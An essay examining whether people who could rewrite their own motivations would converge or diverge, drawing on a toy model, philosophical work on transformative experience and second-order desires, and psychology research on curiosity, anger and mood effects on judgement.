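# Path dependence in value change: how the starting state and the procedure of self-revision shape where reflection ends

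## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

In economics and political science, a process is path dependent if its history shapes where it ends up. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. As more typists learned that layout and more textbooks taught it, each new buyer had more reason to choose it, so it stayed in use. Values may be path dependent too. What people care about changes over their lives, partly because of events and partly because they examine their own wants and try to change them. Two people who start with different values, or who consider the same questions in a different order, might settle on different values and keep them.

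Suppose a person could rewrite their own motivations directly, look at the result, and rewrite them again until they were content. How much would the result depend on their state of mind at the start, and how much on the rules they followed? Nobody can do this yet. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill lists the means people have now: a new social circle, different media, meditation, drugs. These are clumsy, and their effects are hard to predict. Evidence therefore has to come from cases that only partly resemble self-rewriting.

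### Who makes the claim, and who doubts it

*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online resources for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives one version of the claim. It argues against the hope that a clever enough AI would reflect its way to human values, but it starts with people. When people find some parts of themselves ugly and others beautiful, they use their present values to decide which parts to tone down and which to strengthen. Natural selection shaped humans to spread their genes, yet most people who reflect on their lives would rather love a few children than spend all their time in sperm or egg donor clinics, because they choose by their own preferences. Each round of revision starts from the preferences left by the last, so a small initial difference can persist and grow. Yudkowsky and Soares expect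 that subtle shifts at the outset can produce "vastly different endpoints".

It is hard to dispute that people use their present preferences to decide how to revise their values, but the differences between them need not grow as a result. A hot-tempered person who dislikes their temper can be moved by that dislike to get rid of it, and so become more like calmer people.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer anecdotal evidence from human life. They know several adults who trace much of their personal philosophy, and of who they became, to a single thought they had on a particular day when they were about five, six or seven. These people tend to say that the thought did not feel inevitable. If something had prevented it that day, it might not have come two days later, or not with the same force. The reports are suggestive, but nobody can rerun those childhoods without the thought. Adults' memories of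 being six are also unreliable, and a child disposed to think such things might have reached the same outlook some other way.

MacAskill's version is more general. Even if people make nothing permanent, their final beliefs and preferences could depend strongly on the ones they began with, or on their first choices about how to modify them. One mechanism is that people can choose a preference along with a desire to keep it. MacAskill's example is a person who chooses to want to obey a favoured religious teacher and to want to keep that desire. That person will probably keep both desires in later revisions.

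The contrary view is that reflection would lead most people to similar values. Mathematicians call a set of starting points that all lead to the same resting place a basin of attraction, as rain that falls anywhere in a valley drains into one river. The forum post *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* raises the possibility that human values sit in a wide basin, so that someone who began with distorted values would still arrive at the right ones.

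In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill warn against taking comfort from how much people agree today. Two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles, and humanity has done very little reflection so far. This analogy assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards the same place. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that better thinking could bring people's views closer together by removing factual mistakes and slips of reasoning, on which much moral disagreement may rest. They doubt that it would produce full agreement, because reflection has what they call "free parameters". People have to decide how to resolve conflicts among their preferences, how much weight to give intuition against simple principle, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far from their present outlook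 they are willing to move. Two people could answer these questions differently without either of them making an error.

### Three people on the first morning

Three hypothetical people are about to edit themselves. One is curious, one angry and one paranoid. No study has followed such a trio. The curious person might start by adding interests. The angry person might decide that patience is a weakness and remove it. The paranoid person might refuse every edit that others suggest, then lock their settings so that nobody can tamper with them.

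The three drift apart in this version of the story, but it is just as easy to tell one in which they don't. The angry person may hate being angry, and this second-order desire (a desire about which desires to have) could lead them to remove the anger in the first session. The paranoid person may be exhausted by suspicion and long to be free of it. Since both versions are plausible, the plausibility of either is weak evidence, and stronger evidence has to come from what research has found about real curiosity, anger and suspicion.

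### The terms

Values are what a person cares about for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. The distinction is less clear in people than in theory, because a means can acquire some value of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone who at first drives to the grocery store only for groceries, grows attached to the route after the hundredth trip, and feels a twinge of loss when they move to another city.

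The starting state is everything about the person when revision begins, including settled traits and passing moods. The angry person may have had a short temper for thirty years or may have just slept badly. Either way, the anger is part of the starting state. The procedure is the set of rules for revision, which cover what the person may change, in what order, on what information, with whose approval, and when to stop. An essay on moral reflection, *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, divides a procedure into an environment, meaning the available options, and a strategy for using them. Strategies range from conservative ones, in which the person protects existing convictions, to open-minded ones, in which the person puts off forming convictions while learning.

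An endpoint is a state the person no longer wants to revise. Path dependence, in the wide sense used here, means that different starting states or orders of revision lead to lastingly different endpoints. Convergence means that different starting states or procedures lead to the same or similar endpoints.

People can reach an endpoint for good or bad reasons. One bad reason is lock-in, a revision that prevents or strongly discourages later revisions. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who chooses unshakeable certainty, after which no new evidence could rationally change the belief. Another bad reason is ignorance. To exclude it, philosophers often imagine a person with full information, who knows and vividly grasps every fact relevant to a choice. A better reason to stop is reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and particular judgements until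 they fit each other. Yudkowsky and Soares use the phrase more loosely, for any state in which core preferences have more or less stopped changing, which is closer to the general idea of an endpoint.

### Three versions of the claim

The trivial version of the claim is that the result of self-revision depends on its inputs. This is true of nearly any process and needs no experiment to establish it. The moderate version adds that at least some people who start with different values, or who revise them in a different order, will still hold different values however long they continue. The strong version adds that the endpoints differ greatly in ways that matter. The three people would treat strangers and raise children differently, and each would object to living in a world that the others had arranged.

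It is easy to argue for the trivial version of the claim and then conclude the strong one. Scott Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, found a similar mistake in the social sciences. Page calls a process outcome dependent if what happens in a given period depends on the past (or on which period it is), and equilibrium dependent if the long-run pattern of outcomes depends on the past. Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but the reverse does not hold, because history can affect the outcome in every period without changing the long-run pattern. Page observes that people who say history matters usually mean in the long run, but their evidence often shows only that one event affected the next.

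### A toy model

A small calculation shows how much the outcome depends on the procedure. A number from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely) represents how far a person trusts others. One person starts at 0.5 and another at 0.3, and each goes through a series of editing sessions.

Under rule A, a session moves trust halfway to 1 if trust is above 0.4, and halfway to 0 if it is below. A person who treated their present leaning as correct and wanted more of it would revise in roughly this way. Under rule B, every session moves trust halfway to 0.6, whatever its current value.

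| Rule and start | After 1 session | After 2 | After 3 | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, from 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.9375 | 1 |
| A, from 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.0375 | 0 |
| B, from 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.5875 | 0.6 |
| B, from 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.5625 | 0.6 |

The two people begin 0.2 apart. After *n* sessions, the gap is 1 − 0.8/2ⁿ under rule A, which approaches 1, and 0.2/2ⁿ under rule B, which is about 0.0002 after ten sessions. The people are the same in both halves of the table, so the difference comes from the procedure. We therefore can't say whether endpoints depend on starting states without specifying the procedure.

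Rule B also illustrates Page's distinction. The two people still differ after every session because they began differently, but they are converging on the same endpoint.

Even under rule A, most differences do not grow. People who start at 0.5 and 0.9 both end at 1, and people who start at 0.05 and 0.35 both end at 0. A difference lasts only if it puts two people on opposite sides of the threshold, so people who start at 0.39 and 0.41 finish at opposite ends. If a bad night lowers someone's trust from 0.5 to 0.3 just before the first session, that person ends with no trust. The same drop after two sessions would take them from 0.875 to 0.675, and they would recover. A passing mood can therefore have a permanent effect under rule A if it comes early and the person is near the threshold.

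Lasting differences can also be small. A third rule might have two resting places, at 0.58 and 0.62, and a person's starting point would determine which one they reached. The moderate version would then be true, but the strong version would be false unless such a small difference in trust changed how the two people lived.

### When order matters

One can also keep the starting state and the edits fixed and change only the order of the edits. Suppose concern for strangers has a weight of 2 in someone's motivations. One edit doubles that weight. Another deletes any concern with a weight below 3. If the person doubles first, the weight rises to 4 and the concern survives the second edit. If they delete first, the weight goes to 0, and doubling it has no effect.

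The order of the edits decides whether a concern survives only if its starting weight is at least 1.5 but below 3. A concern that starts at 3 or more survives in either order, and one that starts below 1.5 disappears in either order. Order matters because deletion removes something that a later edit would have needed. Two edits that each multiply the weight by some number would give the same result in either order.

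Many processes depend heavily on past events but not on their order. Page cites a classic urn model, the Pólya process. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. After two red draws and one blue, in any order, the urn holds three red balls and two blue, so the chance of red on the next draw is three in five. Only the tally of past draws matters. Beliefs can work like this too. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) notes that when a reasoner starts from one set of probabilities and revises it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, the order in which information arrives doesn't affect the final beliefs. We need evidence to tell whether changes in values are more like the tally or the deletion.

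### Four tests for each case

The ideal experiment would run the same person through reflection many times, changing one thing each time. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes a possible version with simulated copies: one copy reads the philosophers Derek Parfit or Peter Singer before discovering the blog LessWrong, and another reads them afterwards. If subtle differences in the set-up led the copies to adopt very different values with confidence, that person's values would be what the essay calls under-defined. Without copies, researchers have to rely on different people or partial changes. Four questions help determine how much a given case can show.

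To separate the effects of the starting state and the procedure, a comparison has to vary only one of them. In life the two tend to vary together, since an angry person may also consult different friends and stop reflecting sooner. In the toy model, suppose the person who starts at 0.5 uses rule B and finishes at 0.6, while the person who starts at 0.3 uses rule A and finishes at 0. An observer might blame the second person's low starting trust, but that person would also have reached 0.6 under rule B.

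Researchers also need repeated measurements to tell whether the difference lasted. After one session the two people differ under both rules, and a single measurement cannot show whether the gap between them is growing or shrinking. A study that lasts one afternoon can therefore establish little more than outcome dependence.

It also matters whether the people concerned would endorse the difference on reflection. If the angry person calms down and regrets the edits, they had not reached an endpoint. But approval alone is weak evidence because of self-endorsement, in which a process of revision produces the values that then approve of it. Someone who has edited themselves into total distrust will probably think the editing was wise. A more demanding check is to show each person the other's endpoint and how the other reached it, and see whether either wants to change their own values.

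The last question is whether the difference concerned values, or only opinions and choices. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Evidence of convergence has to meet the same standard. People with very different outlooks agree that health and wealth are worth having, but both are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may be about means. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect much of this agreement to break down once people have enough of the means and turn to the ends they want them for.

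## A curious person rewrites their motivations

The curious person first gives themselves a taste for plainsong, which has always bored them. This leads them to a monastery that takes guests, where they like the silence more than they expected. In the next session they turn up their liking for solitude and turn down their interest in promotion at work. Both changes please them, and since curiosity led to both, they turn up their curiosity too. By the tenth session they own very little, know a great deal about medieval notation and see their old friends once a year.

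Each step made sense to the person taking it, but it is hard to say whether they have learned something or merely drifted. On a hopeful reading, curiosity corrects mistakes, because a curious person keeps meeting facts, people and ways of life they would otherwise have missed, and finds out that some of what they wanted was not worth wanting. Two curious people who began with very different values would explore much of the same world and come to value more similar things, as under rule B in the toy model. On a gloomier reading, each discovery changes what the person looks for next, and small steps lead them to values they would have rejected outright at the start. Two curious people with different first discoveries could then end up with very different values.

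### Experiences that change the chooser

Both readings assume that a person can judge beforehand what is worth trying. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that nobody can do this for some choices. In the standard theory of rational choice, a rational person picks the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. This calculation requires a value for every outcome. Paul argues that when the value lies in what an experience feels like, a person who has never had one like it can't learn that value from other people's descriptions.

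One of Paul's examples is durian, a pungent fruit from Southeast Asia. People who have eaten it struggle to say what it tastes like, so a newcomer has to guess. Still, trying durian leaves a person much the same. A transformative experience also changes what the person wants. A year in the monastery might do this. Someone deciding whether to go would then have to guess what the year would be like, and would be judging it by preferences different from the ones they would have at the end.

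Cognitive modelling suggests how people can judge the value of experiences they haven't had. Someone who likes green and purple grapes can recognise a yellow grape by its shape and infer that they will probably like it too. A statistical model can do the same by sorting experiences into nested categories, such as grapes, fruit and food. The less a new thing resembles anything familiar, the vaguer the model's prediction. The model can also attach a value to novelty itself, so that the value of trying durian is the expected pleasure of the taste plus a bonus (or a penalty) for discovering a new kind of food. The bonus is large for a curious person, so they have a reason to try durian even if they have almost no idea how it tastes.

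The philosopher Richard Pettigrew answers the other half by weighting the values of the present self and the later one. Suppose the curious person now rates a solitary life at −2, but would rate it at 8 after living it for a year. If the present self's rating has weight *w*, the combined value is 8(1 − *w*) − 2*w*, or 8 − 10*w*, and the year is worth it whenever *w* is below 0.8. Paul objects that the present self picks the weights, and the later self might pick different ones.

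Pettigrew's proposal shows that such a choice can be rational, but the result still depends on the starting state. Two equally curious people with weights of 0.7 and 0.9 would make opposite choices about the monastery, even if both did the arithmetic correctly. A year later, each might be glad of their own choice.

### Curiosity about the other side

The best-known evidence for the hopeful interpretation concerns politics. Given a choice, people tend to read what suits their side. In 2017, Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues tested whether people who are curious about science do the same.

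In the experiment described in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, each subject saw two headlines about climate change and picked the story that interested them more. One headline reported evidence of human-caused warming, and the other reported evidence that cast doubt on it. The researchers presented the first as surprising and the second as unsurprising to some subjects, and did the reverse for the rest. Subjects low in curiosity tended to choose the story that fitted their politics. Curious subjects on both the left and the right preferred a surprising story that went against their politics to an unsurprising one that fitted them. Overall, moderately curious people were 32 percentage points more likely than moderately incurious people to choose the story that went against their side, with a margin of error of 19 points.

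Other mental strengths do not seem to help in this way. In *Science comprehension without curiosity is no virtue*, Kahan says that skill with numbers, a habit of reflection and even active open-mindedness all go with more political polarisation over science, and that curiosity is the exception. In the team's earlier surveys, views of disputed risks tended to move in the same direction on both political sides as curiosity rose.

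This is encouraging, but it falls well short of convergence. Two groups can move in the same direction and stay just as far apart. The headline task recorded only which story people chose, and a person can read an opposing story with great interest without being persuaded. The subjects could also choose a story because it was surprising, so their choices may show an appetite for novelty more than a wish to be corrected. If so, they might neglect opposing evidence that is important but familiar. And since the researchers measured curiosity rather than assigning it, something else about curious people could explain the result. The two sides also disagreed about a matter of fact. Liberals and conservatives could come to agree on how fast the ice is melting and still disagree about what they owe to future generations.

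Later evidence is mixed on whether curious people judge information well. In a preregistered study, Dawson et al. (2024) found that curiosity, along with positive attitudes to science and several other traits, was more strongly related than numerical skill to engaging with information and telling reliable evidence from unreliable. But *The Impact of Epistemic Curiosity on Traffic Risky Behavior* (2025) cites research in which curious people were more inclined to believe false information. If that is right, a person who increased their curiosity but not their scepticism might adopt false beliefs as fast as they dropped them.

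### Answers that people would rather not have

Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan's *The Pandora Effect* (2016) describes four experiments on a less flattering side of curiosity. In one, 54 students waited in a room with ten pens, supposedly left over from an earlier study, five of which gave an electric shock when clicked. For half the students, the shock pens had red stickers and the safe ones had green. For the other half, every sticker was yellow. Students who could not tell the pens apart clicked about five of them, while those who could clicked about one green and two red, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*.

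The difference in pain was smaller than the difference in clicks. If half the yellow pens were live, as Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good* reports, five clicks would bring two or three shocks, compared with two for the students who knew which pens were live. Another of the experiments gives clearer evidence that curiosity made people feel worse. Participants faced 48 buttons that each played the sound of either running water or fingernails on a chalkboard. Those whose buttons were mostly unlabelled pressed about 39, and those whose buttons were mostly labelled pressed about 28. The more buttons people pressed, the worse they felt afterwards.

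Yagi, FitzGibbon and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty drives exploration of negative information across younger and older adults*, adapted another of Hsee and Ruan's tasks, in which people decide whether to uncover a picture of an unpleasant insect. Across four studies with 407 people, participants mostly uncovered more unpleasant pictures when they were uncertain what was underneath, but the effect was often small. In the first study, 35 Japanese students uncovered 47% of the unpleasant pictures when they didn't know which creature was underneath, and 32% when they did. In the second, older adults showed the effect but young adults didn't (29% against 28%). In the largest, with 180 people online, the figures were 29% and 23%. Uncertainty made no reliable difference when the pictures were neutral or pleasant.

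Yagi and colleagues also measured people's curiosity with questionnaires, but the scores did not predict who uncovered unpleasant pictures under uncertainty. The trait that the imagined editor recognises as curiosity, and might want to strengthen, may therefore have little to do with the urge to click the yellow pen. Other evidence on this urge is mixed. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (2022), participants offered several kinds of shock showed no clear preference for the unpredictable one, although many said afterwards that they had shocked themselves out of curiosity.

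People may take such risks out of curiosity even when they understand the odds. In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) showed people magic tricks and offered them a gamble. If they won, they might learn the secret, and if they lost, they could expect an electric shock. The more curious people were about a trick, the more often they gambled, both in a first group of 32 and in a second group of 29. The second group also estimated their chances before each decision, and the researchers found no sign that curiosity distorted these estimates. In brain scans of 61 more people, accepting a gamble was associated with greater activity in the striatum, a region involved in reward, whether the prize was an answer or food.

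If curiosity, unlike hunger, grows when it is satisfied, that would matter a great deal for self-editing. *Age-Related Changes in Curiosity* (2025) offers limited evidence from a single session. People rated their curiosity about photographs, learned part of the story behind each one, and rated how much they wanted to know the rest. An interesting story raised the second rating. Higher initial curiosity raised it too, but the effect was only about half as large. So curiosity can reinforce itself as long as the answers stay interesting, but dull answers reduce it.

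Uncertainty may also slow a curious person's changes to their motivations. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* (2026), people who already knew a fair amount tended to explore whichever option they were less sure about, but this tendency no longer held once their overall uncertainty passed a threshold. A person who had just changed half their tastes might likewise want some familiar ground before changing the rest. Price also affects curiosity. *Counterfactual curiosity in real decisions* (2024) found that people were keen to see what they would have got from a choice they had not made, even though the information was useless to them. Even a minimal price sharply reduced their interest.

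These experiments make it plausible that curiosity could lead a person into situations they would not have chosen. They don't show whether the person's values would then change, because none of them followed participants for years or measured what participants cared about for its own sake.

### Would curiosity be edited out?

So far the curious person has used curiosity to choose edits to their motivations, but they could also edit the curiosity itself. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another part of the online resources for their book. They write about AI, but their argument applies to any mind that can revise itself.

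This case relies on a distinction from an earlier forum post, *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. "Curiosity" can refer to useful behaviour, such as noticing a surprise and pursuing it until it makes sense; to the drive that evolution used to produce that behaviour in humans; or to something people enjoy and value for its own sake. Any mind that wants to get things done needs the behaviour, but the human drive isn't the only way to produce it.

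An alternative that requires no feeling of curiosity is to calculate the value of information. Suppose someone has a job worth 5 to them and could move to another that is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. Both jobs are worth 5 on average. If the person could find out first, they would move only if the new job was worth 10 and otherwise keep the job worth 5, for an average of 7.5. Finding out is therefore worth 2.5, and they should investigate if the drawbacks of doing so amount to less than that.

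An obvious objection is that the value of some discoveries can't be estimated in advance, as when someone pokes at an odd patch of ground for no reason and finds buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a calculating mind could notice how often such poking had been worthwhile before, and adopt a policy of checking odd patches whenever doing so took little effort. It might even do better than human curiosity, which evolved long before science. People were long satisfied with the story that Thor throws lightning, and students are often bored by the mathematics that explains lightning.

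A mind with the drive would therefore have a reason to swap it for the calculation, unless it was fond of its curiosity, in which case the swap would destroy something it valued. Describing how good curiosity feels could not persuade a mind without the drive to adopt it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to offering a person a drug that makes opening car doors delightful. Few people would want the drug, because they open car doors to get into cars.

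A commenter on the forum post reasonably asked how a mind would become good enough at planning to do without curiosity. Curiosity gives a learner something to work for before it can calculate what is worth learning. This does not refute the argument, since the mind could drop its curiosity later. But the timing matters, because a mind that dropped it too early might never learn enough to notice the mistake.

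Replacing curiosity with calculation has another drawback, at least for a person. The calculation scores every discovery by the person's current values. By those values the solitary life was worth −2, so someone who went only by them would never have gone to the monastery. The visitor went out of curiosity. A person who replaced curiosity with calculation would probably keep their current values for longer, which could be good or bad. The exception is someone who is unsure what they value. They could visit to find out, much as a person who thinks they love orange juice might try several brands before deciding.

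Most humans like being curious, so they seem unlikely to delete their curiosity. But Yudkowsky and Soares note that culture plays a large part in how much people endorse and cultivate the trait. Someone raised to think of it as nosiness could be curious without liking it, and might reduce it in the first session of self-revision.

Even people who love their curiosity might remove some of it. In Hsee and Ruan's experiment with insect pictures, participants who first had to predict how they would feel about their choice uncovered fewer pictures and ended up happier. Someone editing their own motivations would presumably make a similar prediction, and might remove the urge to look up an ex-partner's wedding photographs while keeping the urge to understand lightning. Whether they would do so depends on what else they value, since a person can reasonably prefer knowing to feeling good.

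A thoughtful curious person would probably change what they are curious about rather than become more curious about everything. For example, a student who is absorbed by myths about lightning could make the mathematics of lightning just as absorbing. Curious people could end up with different motivations this way, because each would choose new interests based on what already mattered to them. Some might never stop revising, since a person who values novelty for its own sake can always find a reason for another edit. A person who explores as a means to something else has a reason to stop once further search has little left to offer.

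## An angry person rewrites their motivations

Unlike a curious person, an angry person usually thinks they already know what to change. Suppose someone edits their motivations the same evening that a colleague takes credit for six months of their work. They blame their readiness to forgive, so they delete it. Then they delete a small doubt about whether the colleague meant harm. In the next session, without that doubt, several older slights look deliberate too, and they strengthen their wish to see wrongdoers punished.

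Now suppose the same person, just as angry, shouts at their daughter over a spilled drink before editing anything. They are ashamed, so they first edit themselves to be less quick to anger. Once calmer, they notice how often they bring their anger home from work, and they reduce their temper again. A month later they still think the colleague behaved badly, but they no longer lie awake composing speeches about it.

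### Wanting to be angry

The two versions differ in what the person thinks of their anger. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the standard account of such attitudes in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He thought the most important second-order desires are about which desires should move a person to act. He imagined three drug addicts with the same craving. The first hates the craving and fights it. The second is glad of it and would try to revive it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has no view about it and follows whichever desire is strongest.

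Three equally angry people who could edit their own motivations might end up with very different ones. The person who is glad of the anger would protect it and remove whatever weakens it, such as mercy and doubt. The person who hates it would reduce it. The wanton, who doesn't care which motivations they have, would edit only as a means to an end, perhaps deleting their fear of prison so that they could attack a colleague tonight. We can therefore predict little about where someone will end up from how angry they are, unless we also know their attitude to the anger.

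The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is only one more desire, and asked why it should have any special authority. His objection matters here because anger may make a person approve of being angry. Someone who thinks "I'm right to be furious" at nine in the evening may not think so at breakfast. If so, the approval came from the mood, and their attitude to their anger was less settled than they believed.

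The form of the second-order desire also matters. "I want to be angrier" and "I want to be less angry" are directions, and people who follow opposite directions move apart. But many people would rather be angry about the right things and to the right degree, which is a target. People who share a target can converge even if one has to become angrier and the other less angry. For example, under a rule like B in the toy model, people with anger levels of 0.9 and 0.2 who both aimed for 0.4 would be at about 0.46 and 0.38 after three sessions.

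### What anger does to judgement

An angry person usually believes that someone did wrong and is to blame, and that something can be done about it. Fear tends to go with uncertainty and a lack of control. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner proposed that people carry these beliefs over into unrelated matters, an idea they called the appraisal-tendency framework.

Lerner and Keltner's *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) reports four studies of how anger and fear affect people's responses to risk. In the first, 75 students answered questionnaires about how angry and fearful they generally were, then chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Fearful students leaned towards the certain option and angry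 students towards the gamble, whether the question described lives saved or lives lost. In the second study, 601 students estimated their chances of experiencing various good and bad events. Angrier students were more optimistic, as were happier ones, and more fearful students were more pessimistic. In the third, with 118 students, the gap in optimism between angry and fearful students was much wider for ambiguous events than for unambiguous ones. Events were classed as ambiguous or unambiguous by how certain and controllable they had seemed to people in a pre-test. In the fourth, Lerner and Keltner induced anger or fear in the participants and found the same contrast, which suggests that the emotions caused it.

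Later work supports only part of this. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three studies with 780 Americans online, using methods fixed in advance. They found support for the framework on optimism in general and on optimism about good events and ambiguous ones, but not on optimism about bad events or on the choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. They also criticized the original because some of its results had missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (with *p* values of 0.055 and 0.08), even with a lenient form of the test.

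Lu and colleagues report in their manuscript that angry people in the sample tended to be fearful as well (a correlation of 0.54), and that angrier people were slightly less optimistic overall (−0.15). Any evidence that anger raises optimism therefore has to come from comparing people who differ in anger but are equally fearful and happy. This is a fair test of the theory, but it may not describe the imagined editor, since few angry people are only angry. Someone whose colleague has just taken credit for their work may also be frightened for their job.

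Lu and colleagues did not repeat the fourth study, so their results cannot show what anger causes. *Emotion, Decision, and Risk* gives better evidence, from an experiment with real money. Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez used a writing task to make people angry or afraid. When participants then chose between lotteries, the angry ones took more risks than the fearful ones. When the risk depended on what another person would do, the angry ones took fewer. An angry self-editor might likewise risk a drastic edit of their own but refuse to rely on a friend's advice about it.

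*Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) also raises the possibility that anger has more influence when the risky act is a response to the offence itself. There is some evidence of this kind from the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Americans who were mainly angry rated the risk of further attacks lower than those who were mainly afraid, and supported tougher policies, according to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003).

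### A decision that outlived the mood

These effects could all be temporary, in which case people could choose again once their anger had passed, and little would be lost. *The enduring impact of transient emotions on decision making* (Andrade and Ariely, 2009) tested whether a choice made in a particular mood affects later choices after the mood has gone.

The researchers recruited 110 students and told them they were taking part in several unrelated studies. Some watched a five-minute film clip in which a man smashes his firm's architectural models after an arrogant boss fires him. Others watched a clip from the comedy *Friends*. Each then wrote about a similar experience of their own. The first group rated their anger at an average of 5.2 on a nine-point scale, and the second group rated theirs at 1.3.

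These students then played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The researchers had secretly limited the proposers to two options, and 93% of proposers chose to offer $2.50. Of the students who received this offer, 73% of the angry ones rejected it, compared with 40% of the happy ones.

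The students then spent about 20 minutes on a dull task with neutral pictures. By the end, the two groups no longer differed reliably in anger (2.8 and 3.1). They played again with new partners, this time making offers instead of receiving them. Those who had been angry kept $5.80 on average, and those who had been happy kept $6.50. In a last game, where the partner had to accept any offer, they kept an average of $7 and $8 respectively, though this difference could more easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

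The angry group made more generous offers, whereas lingering anger would probably have made their offers meaner. Andrade and Ariely argue that people treated their first choice as evidence of what they cared about. Someone who had turned down $2.50 would conclude that they valued fairness, and later act on that. Alternatively, they may have expected other people to reject low offers too, and offered more to be safe. The last game counts somewhat against this, because the partner could not refuse.

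The experiment is a small-scale model of path dependence. The students watched randomly assigned clips, so apart from chance differences, the groups differed at the start only in their mood. Both groups then went through the same procedure. The mood changed a decision, the decision seems to have changed how the students saw themselves, and they treated strangers differently even after the mood had passed. This effect could be much stronger in self-revision. Only the memory of their first choice influenced the students, whereas a person who deleted their mercy while angry would make every later choice without it.

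The evidence for the middle step is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. A student's first choice predicted their later offer, and once the analysis accounted for that choice, the film clip made no reliable difference. But the first choice was not randomly assigned, and students who cared more about fairness to begin with would have been more likely both to reject a poor offer and to make a good one. The analysis also covered only 51 students who received the unfair offer, too few to rule out a modest direct effect of the clip.

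The experiment also ended within a single session, and the last two decisions were about a minute apart. Andrade and Ariely leave open whether the preference for fairness would have lasted, but they cite work on longer periods, including a 1966 study by Freedman and Fraser. In that study, people who had signed a petition to keep California beautiful were more willing, two weeks later, to put a large road-safety sign on their lawn. Ottati and Isbell found in 1996 that a mood could still affect people's opinion of a political candidate after a week. In Page's terms, these studies show only outcome dependence and leave equilibrium dependence open.

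### How far moods move moral judgement

Rejecting $2.50 is a minor decision, but anger could do more damage if moods also changed what people thought was right and wrong. Psychologists have mostly tested this with disgust, which a bad smell can cause without any moral content. Anger is harder to separate from moral judgement because it usually includes the thought that someone has done wrong.

Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 experiments that used foul smells, film clips, bitter drinks and the like to disgust people, then asked them to judge wrongdoing. On average, disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen disgusted person would have about a 53% chance of judging more harshly than a randomly chosen person who was not disgusted. The effect was 0.17 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished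 ones, which suggests that researchers were more likely to publish experiments that found an effect. After a statistical correction for this bias, the effect was −0.01, which is effectively zero.

*Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), a newer review, gives a higher estimate of 0.30 for the effect of passing disgust, based on 61 studies. But it included only peer-reviewed publications, so it lacked the unpublished results that greatly lowered the earlier estimate. It also counted a wider range of outcomes, such as attitudes to other groups, and the results varied enormously from study to study. The lower estimate seems the better guide to how a passing mood affects moral judgements.

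Anger might still affect moral judgment more than disgust does. In one experiment that Landy and Goodwin describe, people who heard an irritating noise judged harm and unfairness more severely, but not offences against purity. A single experiment is weak evidence, especially when so many similar results about disgust proved fragile.

Lasting dispositions are more clearly connected with moral judgement than moods are. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a correlation of 0.23 (roughly equivalent to a difference of 0.47 standard deviations) between how easily people are disgusted and how severely they judge, across 512 results from 72,443 people. The correlation may have little to do with disgust in particular, since *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* reports that people who are sensitive to many other feelings also make more extreme judgements, including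 on non-moral matters. It also doesn't show that the feelings cause the judgements. Still, it suggests that, at least for moral opinions, we should worry more about thirty years of bad temper than about one bad evening.

But as in the toy model, even a weak mood can have a lasting effect on someone near a threshold, such as a person almost evenly split between keeping their mercy and deleting it. The mood would matter little if they could easily reverse the edit next week, but much more if the edit changed how they make the next decision.

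### Sleeping on it

An obvious remedy is a rule that nobody may edit themselves within a day of losing their temper. Anger often fades within minutes, and the wait would be a small burden. Research on bargaining gives the idea some support. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel (2011), in *Let Me Sleep on It*, found that people accepted fewer than 20% of low offers in the ultimatum game when they had to answer at once, and 60 to 80% when they answered after about ten minutes. But Jörg Oechssler, Andreas Roider and Patrick Schmitz (2015), in *Cooling Off in Negotiations*, found that a 24-hour delay reduced rejections only when people were playing for lottery tickets, not when they were playing for cash. Some people still reject a bad offer the next day, and their refusal was probably never just a matter of mood.

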